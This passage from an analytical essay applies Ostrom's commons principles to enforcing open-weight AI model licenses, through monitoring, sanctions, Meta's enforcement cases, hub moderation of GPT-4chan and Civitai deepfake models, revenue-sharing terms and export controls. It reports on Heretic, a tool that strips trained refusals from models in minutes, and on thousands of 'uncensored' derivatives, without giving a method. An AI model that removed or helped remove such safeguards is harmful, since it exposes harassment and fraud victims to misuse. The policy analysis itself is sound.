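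The result counts somewhat against Singleton and Taylor's view that community matters more than rules, because monitoring was associated with better forests even where trust was weaker. That is mildly encouraging for model weights, whose users mostly don't know one another. But forest users can spot fresh stumps by walking through the forest, and a forester can independently judge the state of the trees. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much people misuse a model.

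Fynn came closest to being a village monitor in the Cursor case, since Fynn used the tool and checked it without being asked. The post drew 2.6 million views, but that reward depended on exposing a famous company, and exposing an unknown harasser would attract much less attention. This kind of monitoring also happens only when someone is curious and the company has been careless.

A host can monitor much more regularly, but its reviewers answer to the company, unlike the monitors with the best record in the review by Cox and colleagues. A host could move closer to Ostrom's principle by letting representatives of its users and of people harmed by misuse examine how many accounts it flags and how often it is wrong.

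### The cost in privacy

A farmer in Valencia who watched a neighbor's canal gate could tell when the neighbor was watering, but a reviewer who reads someone's conversations with a model may learn about more private matters, such as an illness, a divorce or an unannounced product. In the example above, a program would scan all one million deployments, and reviewers would then look into 19,800 that had broken no rule.

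Many people run open weights to keep their data private. A hospital, for instance, may want to summarize patients' records without sending them to another company. If a license required the software to report on its use, the hospital would have to give up this privacy or choose another model, while a fraudster would remove the reporting.

Identifying which model a service runs intrudes on privacy much less than monitoring what the model is used for. With Zhang and colleagues' method, an investigator sends the service 160 queries and reads nobody else's messages. A licensor can therefore look for companies that use its model without a required license, with little effect on their customers' privacy. To enforce a ban on harassment before a victim complains, someone would have to read what customers write.

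A host could reduce the intrusion by scanning only for a few severe harms, promptly deleting requests that the scan doesn't flag, and limiting human reviewers to the parts of a flagged conversation they need to judge it. But with less to read, reviewers would find it harder to tell whether a user is writing a novel or seeking help with a crime.

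## Penalties and the record of enforcement by developers

A licensor that finds a violation of its terms must decide how to respond. In the villages Ostrom studied, the fine for a first offense was usually a few coins or some sake. A farmer who took water out of turn might have misjudged the time or been about to lose a crop, and a ruinous fine could have turned a farmer who usually complied against the rules. Small fines are also easier to impose, since a guard may ignore an offense if the only punishment is severe.

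### Fines and talk in the laboratory

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether penalties work without an outside authority. They compared groups that could talk, groups whose members could fine each other, and groups that talked once and could then fine each other repeatedly.

Eight players received tokens each round and divided them between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared pool. If the group put *X* tokens into the pool, it paid out 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, which is 18*X* − 0.25*X*² cents more than the same tokens would have earned in the safe investment. This surplus peaks at 324 cents when *X* is 36 and falls to zero when *X* is 72. But if the other seven players each put in 8 tokens, the eighth also earns most by putting in 8, which brings the total to 64 tokens and the surplus to only 128 cents, about 40 percent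 of the maximum.

Players who could neither talk nor fine each other overused the pool. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports that in one set of games, groups with 10 tokens per player averaged 37 percent of the maximum. Groups with 25 tokens averaged −3 percent, so they would have done slightly better to leave the pool alone. The tests of talk and fines gave these results for 25-token groups:

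| What players could do | Average share of the maximum surplus | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk repeatedly, without fines | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, then use fines they had chosen to adopt | 93% | 90% |

Players had to pay a fee to fine someone else. When they could not talk to each other, the fines reduced overuse, but the fees and fines cost more than the improvement was worth. Groups that had agreed on a limit and chosen to enforce it with fines needed few of them. These groups may also have been more cooperative to begin with, since other groups chose not to use fines.

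Later experiments support communication more than fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a game, designed by a team that included Ostrom, in which people moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, agreements between players helped, but fines between players raised neither cooperation nor the yield, even when players could also make agreements. That conflicts with the last row of the table, so it isn't clear that fines add much once people have agreed.

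People who download a model can rarely discuss the terms with one another, so their position is closest to the second row. Unlike in that row, however, the licensor would impose the penalties, and outsiders would bear most of the losses from misuse.

### A ladder for model licenses

Graduated sanctions for models could start with a private notice and end with a lawsuit. Among existing licenses, the *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) has the fullest set of these sanctions. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) uses it for models and datasets that the institute considers low-risk. The table compares this license with the Llama 4 license.

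| Step | AI2 ImpACT, low risk | Llama 4 | What makes the step effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Required before termination | Not required | A way to reach the user |
| Time to cure | 30 days | None | A breach that the user can undo |
| Public naming | Allowed after termination for a forbidden use | Not mentioned | A name, and a reputation to lose |
| Loss of updates or support | Not listed separately | Not mentioned | A user who wants later versions |
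| Termination | After a material breach that the user fails to cure | For any breach | A user who will obey or fears a lawsuit |
| Takedown | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A host that will remove the files |
| Lawsuit | User agrees that AI2 may seek an injunction | California courts only | Money, proof and a defendant |

Unlike a village, AI2 may publicly name a violator only after ending the license, though naming would be a natural middle step against a company that cares about its reputation. AI2 also reserves the right to restrict a violator's access remotely, which has the same weakness as in the OpenRAIL licenses.

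The license also tries to address how hard it is for a licensor to prove a financial loss. Users acknowledge that the damage to AI2 may be impossible to measure in money and that forbidden uses will cause it irreparable harm. This should support a request by AI2 for a court to order a user to stop, although the court could still disagree.

The Llama license doesn't require Meta to warn a user before ending the license, though Meta can choose to. The license ends automatically only if the user sues, claiming that Llama infringes the user's intellectual property. If a user puts Llama to a forbidden use, the license continues unless Meta decides to end it.

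AI2's license also has an automatic penalty. People who modify a model must first report what the new version is for, on a short form that AI2 may publish. Anyone who sues another user on the basis of such a report immediately loses the license. AI2 included this penalty so that people would report honestly, without fear that a competitor would use their answers against them.

AI2's ladder of penalties has had little use. The Dolma dataset had an ImpACT license, as McDuff and colleagues note, but AI2 later dropped that license. AI2 had also planned to use ImpACT licenses for OLMo before choosing Apache 2.0.

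### When a breach pays

A person who cares only about money will break a term when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If *G* is the gain, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance of paying, the breach pays when *G* > *pF*. A company that would gain $50,000 and risks a $200,000 penalty is deterred only if *p* is above 25 percent. (This is the condition from Ostrom's herding game when the authority never fines an innocent person.)

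That 25 percent is hard to reach because the licensor must notice the breach, identify the company, sue and win. Suppose it notices 60 percent of such breaches, can always identify the company, sues in half of the cases it notices, and wins half of those suits. Then *p* is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. The expected penalty is $30,000, so the breach is still profitable. The penalty would have to exceed about $333,000 to make it unprofitable.

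If an anonymous user could make the same gain and the licensor can identify only one such user in 100, the chance of paying falls to 0.15 percent and the expected penalty to $300. Deterring this user would take a penalty of more than $33 million, which almost no individual could pay. Identifying more of these users would help far more than raising the penalty in the license.

Small first penalties suit small, repeated breaches. In Castellón, one stolen turn of water was worth little, and the irrigator would be back at the canal within weeks, facing the same guards and a higher fine. Small first penalties are less suited to fraud, because a fraudster may need to succeed only once.

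A cure period deters deliberate breaches even less. A company that ignores the terms until it receives a notice of breach, then complies within 30 days, can keep what it has gained. AI2 may have some protection, because the cure must meet its "reasonable satisfaction" and it could perhaps ask for more than a promise to stop. Still, a cure period mainly helps people who made a mistake. License audits suggest there are many of them, and a missing notice takes minutes to restore. But if a fake nude image has already circulated, deleting the model does not undo the harm.

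For a company that loses its license, the main penalty may be the cost of replacing the model. That cost falls as more good models come out under permissive licenses. By September 2026, Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Willison welcomed for having an Apache 2.0 license instead of the older Llama terms. If a company can switch models for $20,000, the threat of losing its license deters it about as much as a $20,000 fine would, unless it also fears damages or bad publicity.

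### Three actions by Meta

The known record of developers acting against people who broke their terms is short, and Meta accounts for the clearest cases.

| Case | Term at issue | Who was identified | What Meta did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked LLaMA, 2023 | Access for approved researchers only | The owner of a GitHub account | Sent a takedown notice | GitHub applied it to 403 repositories, but other copies remained |
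| ChatBIT, 2024 | No military use | Researchers and their institutions | Called the use unauthorized | No known effect on the researchers |
| Heretic, 2026 | Unclear | The project and its creator | Sent a legal notice | The project removed its Llama derivatives and set up a mirror site |

A single takedown notice can cover many copies of a project when the host cooperates. On March 20, 2023, a firm called OpSec Online sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub. It concerned llama-dl, a project for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights. The firm had looked at a sample of the copies other users had made of the project and stated that all or most of them infringed as well, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of copies.

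Meta didn't need to identify any of those users or prove in court that copyright protects weights. The notice asserts ownership without citing any license term. The leak continued, and the political pressure was directed at Meta. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, described the company's vetting and safeguards as apparently minimal.

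The ChatBIT case is more revealing because the use was detected. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report from November 2024, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 military dialogue records to gather intelligence and inform operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command.

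Meta knew the names and institutions involved and which model was used, and it had a published description of the purpose. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, said that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized" and against the acceptable use policy. Reuters did not report that Meta terminated the license or sued. Meta could have ended the license, but it had no obvious way to make a Chinese military academy delete its copy of the model, and a judgment from a California court would probably have been as hard to enforce there.

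The practical damage may have been small. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the military training data "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what it had achieved. The researchers didn't say whether anybody had put ChatBIT into service. Reuters calls the base model Llama 2 but gives the release date of the original LLaMA, so it is unclear which version of Meta's terms applied. Reuters also found a paper on training electronic warfare strategies with Llama 2 and another on using Llama in policing.

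Meta relaxed the military ban that same month, when Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. One contractor, Scale AI, was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, uses similar to those the Chinese researchers had in mind. Meta soon extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

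A licensor may make exceptions to its own license, and Meta argues in its posts that these governments should follow international law and agreed principles on military AI. But the exceptions changed the rule from one about how people use a model to one about who they are. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government." A military researcher in Brazil was still under the ban and had no say in the decision. The exceptions also did not make the ban easier to enforce against the people it still covered. In July 2025, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, described enforcement as still a challenge.

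Heretic is free software for removing the refusals that developers train into models. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, a company representing Meta contacted the project, which then removed all Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled. The evidence comes from the project's own statement, and Techyon's summary does not identify the clause or right that Meta relied on. Llama 4's policy forbids removing safeguards, so a breach is plausible, but the notice could equally have been a copyright claim.

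The project promptly removed one set of files in response to Meta's letter, as one might expect given that Meta could identify the people involved. But the letter also gave them a reason to make the project harder to reach. They opened a mirror of its software in Germany, planned more, and started work on ways to distribute models without relying on any single company.

Meanwhile, Heretic kept working. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a report from the *Financial Times*, says that journalists used it to strip the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, counted more than 3,500 models made with it and 13 million downloads. Meta declined to comment for the report.

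### Why the record is so short

These cases come from searches of news reports, company statements and published notices for enforcement by Meta. Searching for enforcement by other licensors, or searching court records and complaint forums, could well turn up more. Private letters are especially easy to miss, because there is no public record of them unless somebody publishes them. Missed lawsuits over harmful use are less of a concern, because Henderson and Lemley looked for those and knew of none by the end of 2024.

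A count of known cases is also a poor guide to the number of breaches. If licensors detect 10 percent of breaches and act on 10 percent of those, and 10 percent of those actions become public, three known cases would imply 3,000 breaches. If each rate were 80 percent, they would imply about six.

Breaches are unlikely to be rare, given the relabeled Gemma derivatives and the thousands of models advertised as lacking safeguards, although some of those models' licenses allow the change. Licensors can find a model with "uncensored" in its name without fingerprinting it, so poor detection cannot be the main reason they rarely act against breaches this open. Either they don't think enforcement is worth the money and the legal risk, or they don't mind the breach very much.

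Quiet settlement is more plausible for breaches of commercial terms. Cursor's agreement to use Kimi K2.5, for example, became public only after Fynn exposed the use. Licensors may resolve many such cases by privately agreeing on a fee. They can't resolve harassment cases this way, because they have nothing to sell the victims.

Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice belongs on a different list, because it imposed no particular penalty on the people responsible for the misuse.

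### Whether companies comply without enforcement

McDuff and colleagues claim that license terms deter companies even without aggressive enforcement, which fits the deterrence condition in some cases. A large company is easy to find and may have promised its customers that it has the right to use everything in its product. A buyer or investor may also check that it has this right. For such a company, *F* includes a delayed sale or a broken contract, so even a small *p* may be enough to deter it.

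This argument is strongest for terms that a lawyer can check before launch, such as a limit of 700 million monthly users or a required notice. It is weaker for clauses about conduct, because a legal department may not know that a sales team has started using the company's chatbot to mislead elderly customers. Small companies may not have a legal department.

McDuff and colleagues support the claim by reasoning about how corporations behave, and they interviewed four people who had released models or software under such licenses. People bound by the restrictions might have answered differently. Cursor had arranged permission but left Kimi's name out of the launch, so that episode doesn't settle the matter either.

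Deterrence without enforcement may also wear off. Quasi-voluntary compliance depends on seeing others obey, and a company that watches competitors ignore a license for years without consequence has less reason to keep paying lawyers to study it. McDuff and colleagues warn in their 2025 study that without tools for tracking adherence, cynicism about the licenses might grow and violations might increase.

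A licensor could cheaply test the lowest step of the ladder, a polite notice. Google, for example, could find 400 derivatives of older Gemma models that lack the required terms, send a notice to the uploaders of a random half, and check all 400 after two months. If 10 percent of uploaders would fix the problem without a notice and 20 percent would with one, 200 models in each group would be about enough to detect the difference. The effect of a notice is now a guess, and this test would measure it, though only for people who upload models in public, who are easier to influence than fraudsters.

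### Nowhere cheap to argue

Graduated sanctions need somebody to decide whether a breach happened and how serious it was. Valencia's farmers could get a ruling from their water court on a Thursday morning. If a Llama user thinks Meta has misread the facts, both sides have to go to court in California. A student in Nairobi accused of removing a safety feature would spend more on travel and a lawyer than the model is worth, and suing the student would make just as little sense for Meta.

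Meta asks people to report violations of the Llama 4 policy, then decides what to do, if anything. The complaint forum that McDuff and colleagues propose would be more open, since others could see and discuss each complaint. They point to the Open Source Stack Exchange, a website where people ask and answer questions about open-source software. On a site like that, a confused developer can learn what a license requires, which may resolve many honest mistakes, but the site has no power to make anyone comply.

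The takedown system is the closest thing to a quick and cheap procedure. In the United States, an account holder who thinks a notice is wrong can send a counter-notice, and the host then generally restores the material within 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. The system covers only copyright, so a victim of harassment who owns no rights in the model can't use it. It also doesn't give either side a ruling on whether the use was forbidden.

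McDuff and colleagues mention arbitration and mediation as alternatives to court, and the handling of domain name disputes offers a model. People who register common types of domain agree in advance to a procedure for trademark disputes. A complaint to the World Intellectual Property Organization about a single name costs $1,500 if one panelist decides it. The parties argue in writing, and a decision usually takes about two months. The companies that register names have agreed to carry out the decisions, so a winner can get the name even if the loser never replies.

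A panel like those that decide domain-name disputes could rule on whether an uploader had dropped a required notice or a company needed a commercial license. It would struggle with private misuse, because the complainant often can't identify the user or the model. It would also need someone to carry out its rulings, as domain registrars do, but nobody can do this for copies on private disks.

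## Model hubs and cloud hosts as enforcers

Most people get a model from a hub or pay a company to run it for them. These firms can act without going to court, since a hub can take down a model's page and an inference host can close an account. A hub can see a model's files, description and download count but not how people use the model after downloading it, whereas a host can see the requests people send.

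### Hugging Face and GPT-4chan

In the summer of 2022, the machine learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for extremism. He let a bot running the model post on the board more than 30,000 times, then uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. A graduate student who prompted it there with harmless tweets got a racial slur in one reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another.

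Gorwa and Veale (2024) describe Hugging Face's response in *Moderating model marketplaces*. The company had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticized the project but suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the online demo and one-click deployment. The staff eventually blocked access completely, explaining that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research.

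One user objected that "a model is a tool," and researchers could have used GPT-4chan to study how to detect hate speech. Hugging Face left the discussion page online, so people could still read the arguments.

Delangue's proposal and the final decision are two options from a wider range. Hubs usually learn of a problem from a user's report, and they seem reluctant to remove a model that has any legitimate use.

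| Step | Example | What a determined user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the demo | Delangue's first proposal for GPT-4chan | Download the model and run it |
| Require a login | GitHub, for a face-swapping tool in 2018 | Open an account |
| Show the model to fewer people | An option in Hugging Face's policy | Follow a direct link |
| Admit only approved people | Llama 2 on Hugging Face | Get a copy from someone approved |
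| Remove the model | GPT-4chan | Use a saved copy or another hub |

These steps resemble Ostrom's graduated sanctions, except that they get stricter with the danger of the model rather than with repeated offenses. Most of them apply to everyone who wants the model, including people who have done nothing wrong.

### When a hub enforces a license

By summer 2023, Hugging Face's list of restricted content included malware, sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and anything that violates "an applicable License." The last item could make the hub an enforcer of every license on its site.

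Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users produce recordings of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the underlying voice software's license, which prohibits using the project for religious or political activities. Hugging Face at first concealed who had requested the removal and later said it was the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether officials had applied pressure. In 2021, Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar voice models for breaking Chinese law, and GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

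A hub can therefore enforce a use condition within days, without proving copyright or finding the user. But in this case the condition probably suppressed satire that would be lawful in many countries.

Gorwa and Veale think licenses make poor standards for hubs. Under European law, a platform is expected to remove illegal material it knows about when the illegality is apparent without a detailed legal examination. Breaches of use conditions are rarely that clear. One RAIL license prohibits undeclared realistic depictions of people, so a moderator would have to decide whether a fake nude counts as realistic. Each custom license raises new questions like this. They argue that if hubs have to enforce the terms themselves, licenses are just a "more expensive, less consistent, and more narrowly applicable" way of moderating content.

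They also see a possible benefit in the license's vagueness. A woman who found a model built to imitate her could argue that it violates the license, and a sympathetic hub might agree. But a company or government could make the same argument to remove a legitimate parody.

A hub's own policy can apply to every model it hosts, whatever the license, but the hub still has to enforce it. In 2019, GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women. Gorwa and Veale found several copies on the site in the fall of 2023.

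### Civitai and the deepfake models

Civitai, a hub for image generators, opened in November 2022 with almost no moderation. Its staff told users that they had copied the terms of service from a standard hosting contract and that no one on staff was a lawyer. In mid-2023 the site introduced detailed rules, including a ban on showing real people in a mature or suggestive context. Software scanned uploaded images, and human moderators checked new images from models labeled as representing a real person. Whoever uploaded the model applied that label, so someone planning abuse could leave it off.

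For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. They found 34,439 models with a total of 14.9 million downloads. Nearly all the models they examined were meant to produce realistic images of a particular person. Some of those people were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

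Most of these models are LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a larger image generator. Uploaders said they needed as few as 20 pictures of the person, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers then examined 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and used the names and descriptions to judge which ones imitated real people. They identified roughly 2,000 deepfake models, about 96 percent of which depicted women.

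| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on real people | No content published without their explicit consent | No suggestive images, but no explicit ban on the models |
| Stable Diffusion models that were deepfakes | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux models that were deepfakes | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The difference in rules may explain part of the gap. On Civitai, a model could stay up if its sample images were decent, even when its description hinted at another purpose. But the gap may also reflect the Civitai sample, which included only LoRAs, the type of model most deepfake makers use, and the site's appeal to people who want to make pictures. Hugging Face's rule was stricter, but the 197 deepfake models the researchers found there probably all violated it, since none of the model cards they examined mentioned consent.

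The study counts models, so it does not measure how many abusive images people made with them. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" and far fewer "nude," though those who knew the rules had reason to avoid such tags. Still, there is little doubt that models of adult performers trained on explicit pictures were meant to generate sexual images.

Civitai did better at keeping out models of children. Hawkins and colleagues found none designed to produce realistic images of minors. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material and removing five to ten models a month. A search of names and descriptions would miss disguised models, but this evidence suggests that a hub can reduce open distribution when it tries.

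Hawkins and colleagues recommend banning repeat offenders as well as deleting their models. The celebrity models on Civitai came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975 of them. Requiring evidence of consent before hosting such a model would be a stronger step and would work even when nobody complains.

### Pressure from payment companies

Gorwa and Veale had suggested that outsiders could influence an uncooperative hub through the companies it depended on, including its payment processors. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including respectful portraits as well as fake pornography.

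Two months later, the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, a number equal to about one-seventh of the Oxford count. Nobody knows how many other models people had saved privately. Some users had been preparing for removals since 2023, when Civitai's first strict rules led one user to spend an hour downloading every celebrity model on a list of favorites. In April 2024, Civitai began offering "Vault," private storage that kept a model available to a user even if the site deleted it.

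The ban may still have prevented some abuse, because casual users often give up when something becomes harder to find. How much it prevented depends on how many images those users had been making. Suppose 1,000 people used the removed models, and 700 stopped while 300 found other copies. Abuse would fall by 70 percent if everyone had made the same number of images, but by only 20 percent if the 700 who stopped had made a fifth of the total.

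The Stable Diffusion license had banned harassment and required derivatives to carry the same ban. Neither study mentions a licensor getting any of the deepfake models removed, whereas the payment companies could threaten a hub's income. The payment companies were effective enforcers, but they had no duty to consult the people in the pictures or the artists who lost harmless models, so they hardly fit Ostrom's fourth principle, which calls for accountable monitors.

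### New terms for companies that sell access

New license terms began to target inference hosts in 2026, for commercial reasons. When a host runs an open model, its customers pay the host, and the developer may receive nothing. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, under a license that addresses this.

Kimi K3's license lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, with two main conditions. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in total over any 12 consecutive months. Very popular or high-earning products must display the name "Kimi K3", under the same thresholds as in Kimi K2.5's license. Neither condition applies to purely internal use or to people who reach the model through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

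Willison (2026) noted that Kimi K2's license a year earlier had required large companies only to display the model's name. The blog Interconnected called the new threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

Other Chinese developers chose different terms, which Huxiu compared in August. Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's largest model, has a revenue threshold of $50 million for companies that sell model access and for makers of "AI work assistants," meaning tools for programming and office work like Alibaba's own. Alibaba then released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model that both kinds of business need permission to use commercially, whatever their revenue.

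In April, MiniMax prohibited all commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission. Two months later, it allowed products earning up to $20 million a year to use M3 if they displayed its name and sent the company a single notice.

Small differences in wording change who has to negotiate:

| Company | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup earning $19 million a year, all from model access | Free | Free | Free, with name and notice |
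| Cloud company earning $10 billion, $2 million of it from the model | Needs agreement | Needs agreement | Free, with name and notice |
| Coding assistant earning $60 million, with no sale of model access | Free | Needs agreement | Needs agreement |

The cloud company gets different answers because Moonshot and Alibaba count all of a company's revenue, while MiniMax counts only revenue from the product concerned.

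DeepSeek kept its V4-Pro model under the MIT license, so any host can sell it without asking permission. On the day it released new V4-Pro weights in August, the company raised its own peak price from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens. It evidently hoped to earn money from its service without restricting the weights. Z.ai also used the MIT license for GLM-5.3-Flash that month.

### The revenue-sharing talks

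In late August, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to put K3 on their cloud platforms (summarized in China Economic Review, *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing*, 2026). Moonshot wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3 services. The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal. A later search of news reports found no signed agreement with any of the three, though the companies could have signed one privately.

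Smaller deals already existed. Huxiu reports that DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot that includes help running the model and early access to the next one. Chinasoft, a Chinese IT services company, had announced in July that it would share revenue from Kimi, but did not publish the percentage.

Microsoft's customers could also use K3 before any direct deal. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), the hosting company Fireworks AI was offering it through Microsoft's platform by July 30.

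Large cloud companies are harder to bill than a small host. TMTPost's *免费的代价* (roughly, "The price of free," 2026) identifies three obstacles: dividing up revenue, checking usage and protecting customers' data. Suppose a bank pays a cloud company $30 million a year for many services at a bundled discount. If K3 accounts for 5 percent of the bank's computing but 12 percent of the bundle's total list price, the revenue to be shared could be $1.5 million or $3.6 million. Moonshot's 30 percent share would then be $450,000 or about $1.1 million. To check either figure, Moonshot would need usage records that the cloud company has promised to keep confidential.

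### Why hosts may pay

Terms like these are more likely to work than most use conditions. Hosts advertise the models they sell, so Moonshot can find them without a fingerprint test. There are few large hosts, and each has a known address, lawyers, and customers who dislike interruptions. Most importantly, a host also wants Moonshot's next model. If K3 earns a host $10 million a year and Moonshot takes 30 percent, paying makes sense when early access, technical help and avoiding a legal dispute are worth more to the host than $3 million a year.

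The relationship between Moonshot and the hosts is closer to the one among Ostrom's irrigators than anything else in the market for open weights. The parties expect to deal with each other again, and Moonshot can respond to a breach by withholding something the host wants. This relationship may matter more than the legal text, since it remains doubtful that copyright covers the weights, and the K3 license states no penalty.

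Competition limits what a licensor can charge. A host that finds 30 percent too much can promote DeepSeek's model instead and owe nothing. Some developers also have little to collect so far. Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of model access in China, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below both the Kimi and Qwen thresholds. Huxiu concludes that the licenses have mainly led large companies to negotiate, and that nobody has yet shown they produce significant revenue.

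None of this shows that a license can prevent harm. A host with a thousand fraudsters among its customers would comply with the revenue terms if it had an agreement and paid on time, and Moonshot would receive a share of the fraudsters' fees.

### Could a license make hosts screen for misuse?

A developer could use the same bargaining power to protect people outside the agreement. The agreement could require a host to scan requests for a few severe harms, suspend the accounts of customers who break the rules, and report how many it has suspended. The host could carry out these duties because they concern its own machines.

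The public K3 license contains no such duty. Its only rule about conduct is that use must comply with applicable laws. Huxiu's comparison of the Qwen and MiniMax terms mentions no screening requirement either, though private agreements might contain one. OpenRAIL comes closer, because it treats online access as distribution and requires the host to impose its use restrictions on customers. But as Mitchell pointed out, a host could argue that a sentence in its customer contract is enough.

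Cost alone doesn't explain the omission of a screening duty. If screening cost a host $200,000 a year on K3 revenue of $10 million, it would cost one-fifteenth as much as a 30 percent revenue share. The licensor has less reason to require screening than to charge fees, as with harm clauses in general. A host could also avoid the duty by switching to a model under the MIT license.

Auditing would be difficult too. If cloud companies hesitate to let Moonshot count tokens, they will be more reluctant to let it check how they classify customers' messages. An independent auditor could examine a sample and report only error rates. A law covering every large host would remove the advantage of switching models and would not depend on whether a particular developer cared.

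Moonshot itself responded to misuse by changing the model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3's successor. If that worked, the change also limits people who never use a host, though further training might restore some of the model's hacking skill.

Screening by hosts could matter most for models too large to run at home, because a criminal who wants to use one will probably need an account with a company that runs it. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) predicts that many users will therefore reach it through Moonshot or licensed companies.

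### The American argument over open weights

K3 also started a dispute in Washington about whether Americans should have such models. On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting against Chinese companies that copied American models. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026), Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance.

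The argument for restrictions is particularly strong for hosts. If Moonshot did take American technology, cloud companies that sell K3 would be giving Moonshot computing power, customers and revenue, and officials can easily reach those companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have required American companies to get a license to access their models.

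There is also a safety argument for acting before release, because nobody can recall dangerous weights afterward. This argument applies equally to American and Chinese models, so it supports testing models for dangerous abilities more than banning them by country of origin.

Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed blanket bans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that helps businesses and researchers. He preferred to control exports of advanced chips, prevent large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for powerful models, whether open or closed. Both companies have commercial interests in the issue, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic competes with those models and says others have copied its models.

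A ban might also be impossible to carry out. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) raise this question and ask what a ban would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. A rule made now would come too late for copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

### Export controls at the host

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Large hosts are obvious candidates. A government could forbid them to run a listed model, or require them to get a license before offering it to foreigners.

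An order concerning closed models showed how powerful and crude this kind of enforcement can be. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers worldwide, including Americans, whom the order was not meant to restrict.

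A host that needed to know its customers' nationality or purpose would have to collect identity documents, which would burden many legitimate customers to catch a few offenders. A narrower rule could apply only to customers who buy a lot of computing, or only to models that failed a test for dangerous abilities. Either version would leave most businesses alone but would not stop small-scale fraud.

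Sanctions could even weaken Moonshot's license, which they were meant to make unnecessary. If American companies could not legally pay Moonshot, they could not sign the agreement its license requires. Law-abiding hosts would drop the model and Moonshot would lose the revenue, while anyone willing to ignore the license could keep using the weights.

### Where the users go

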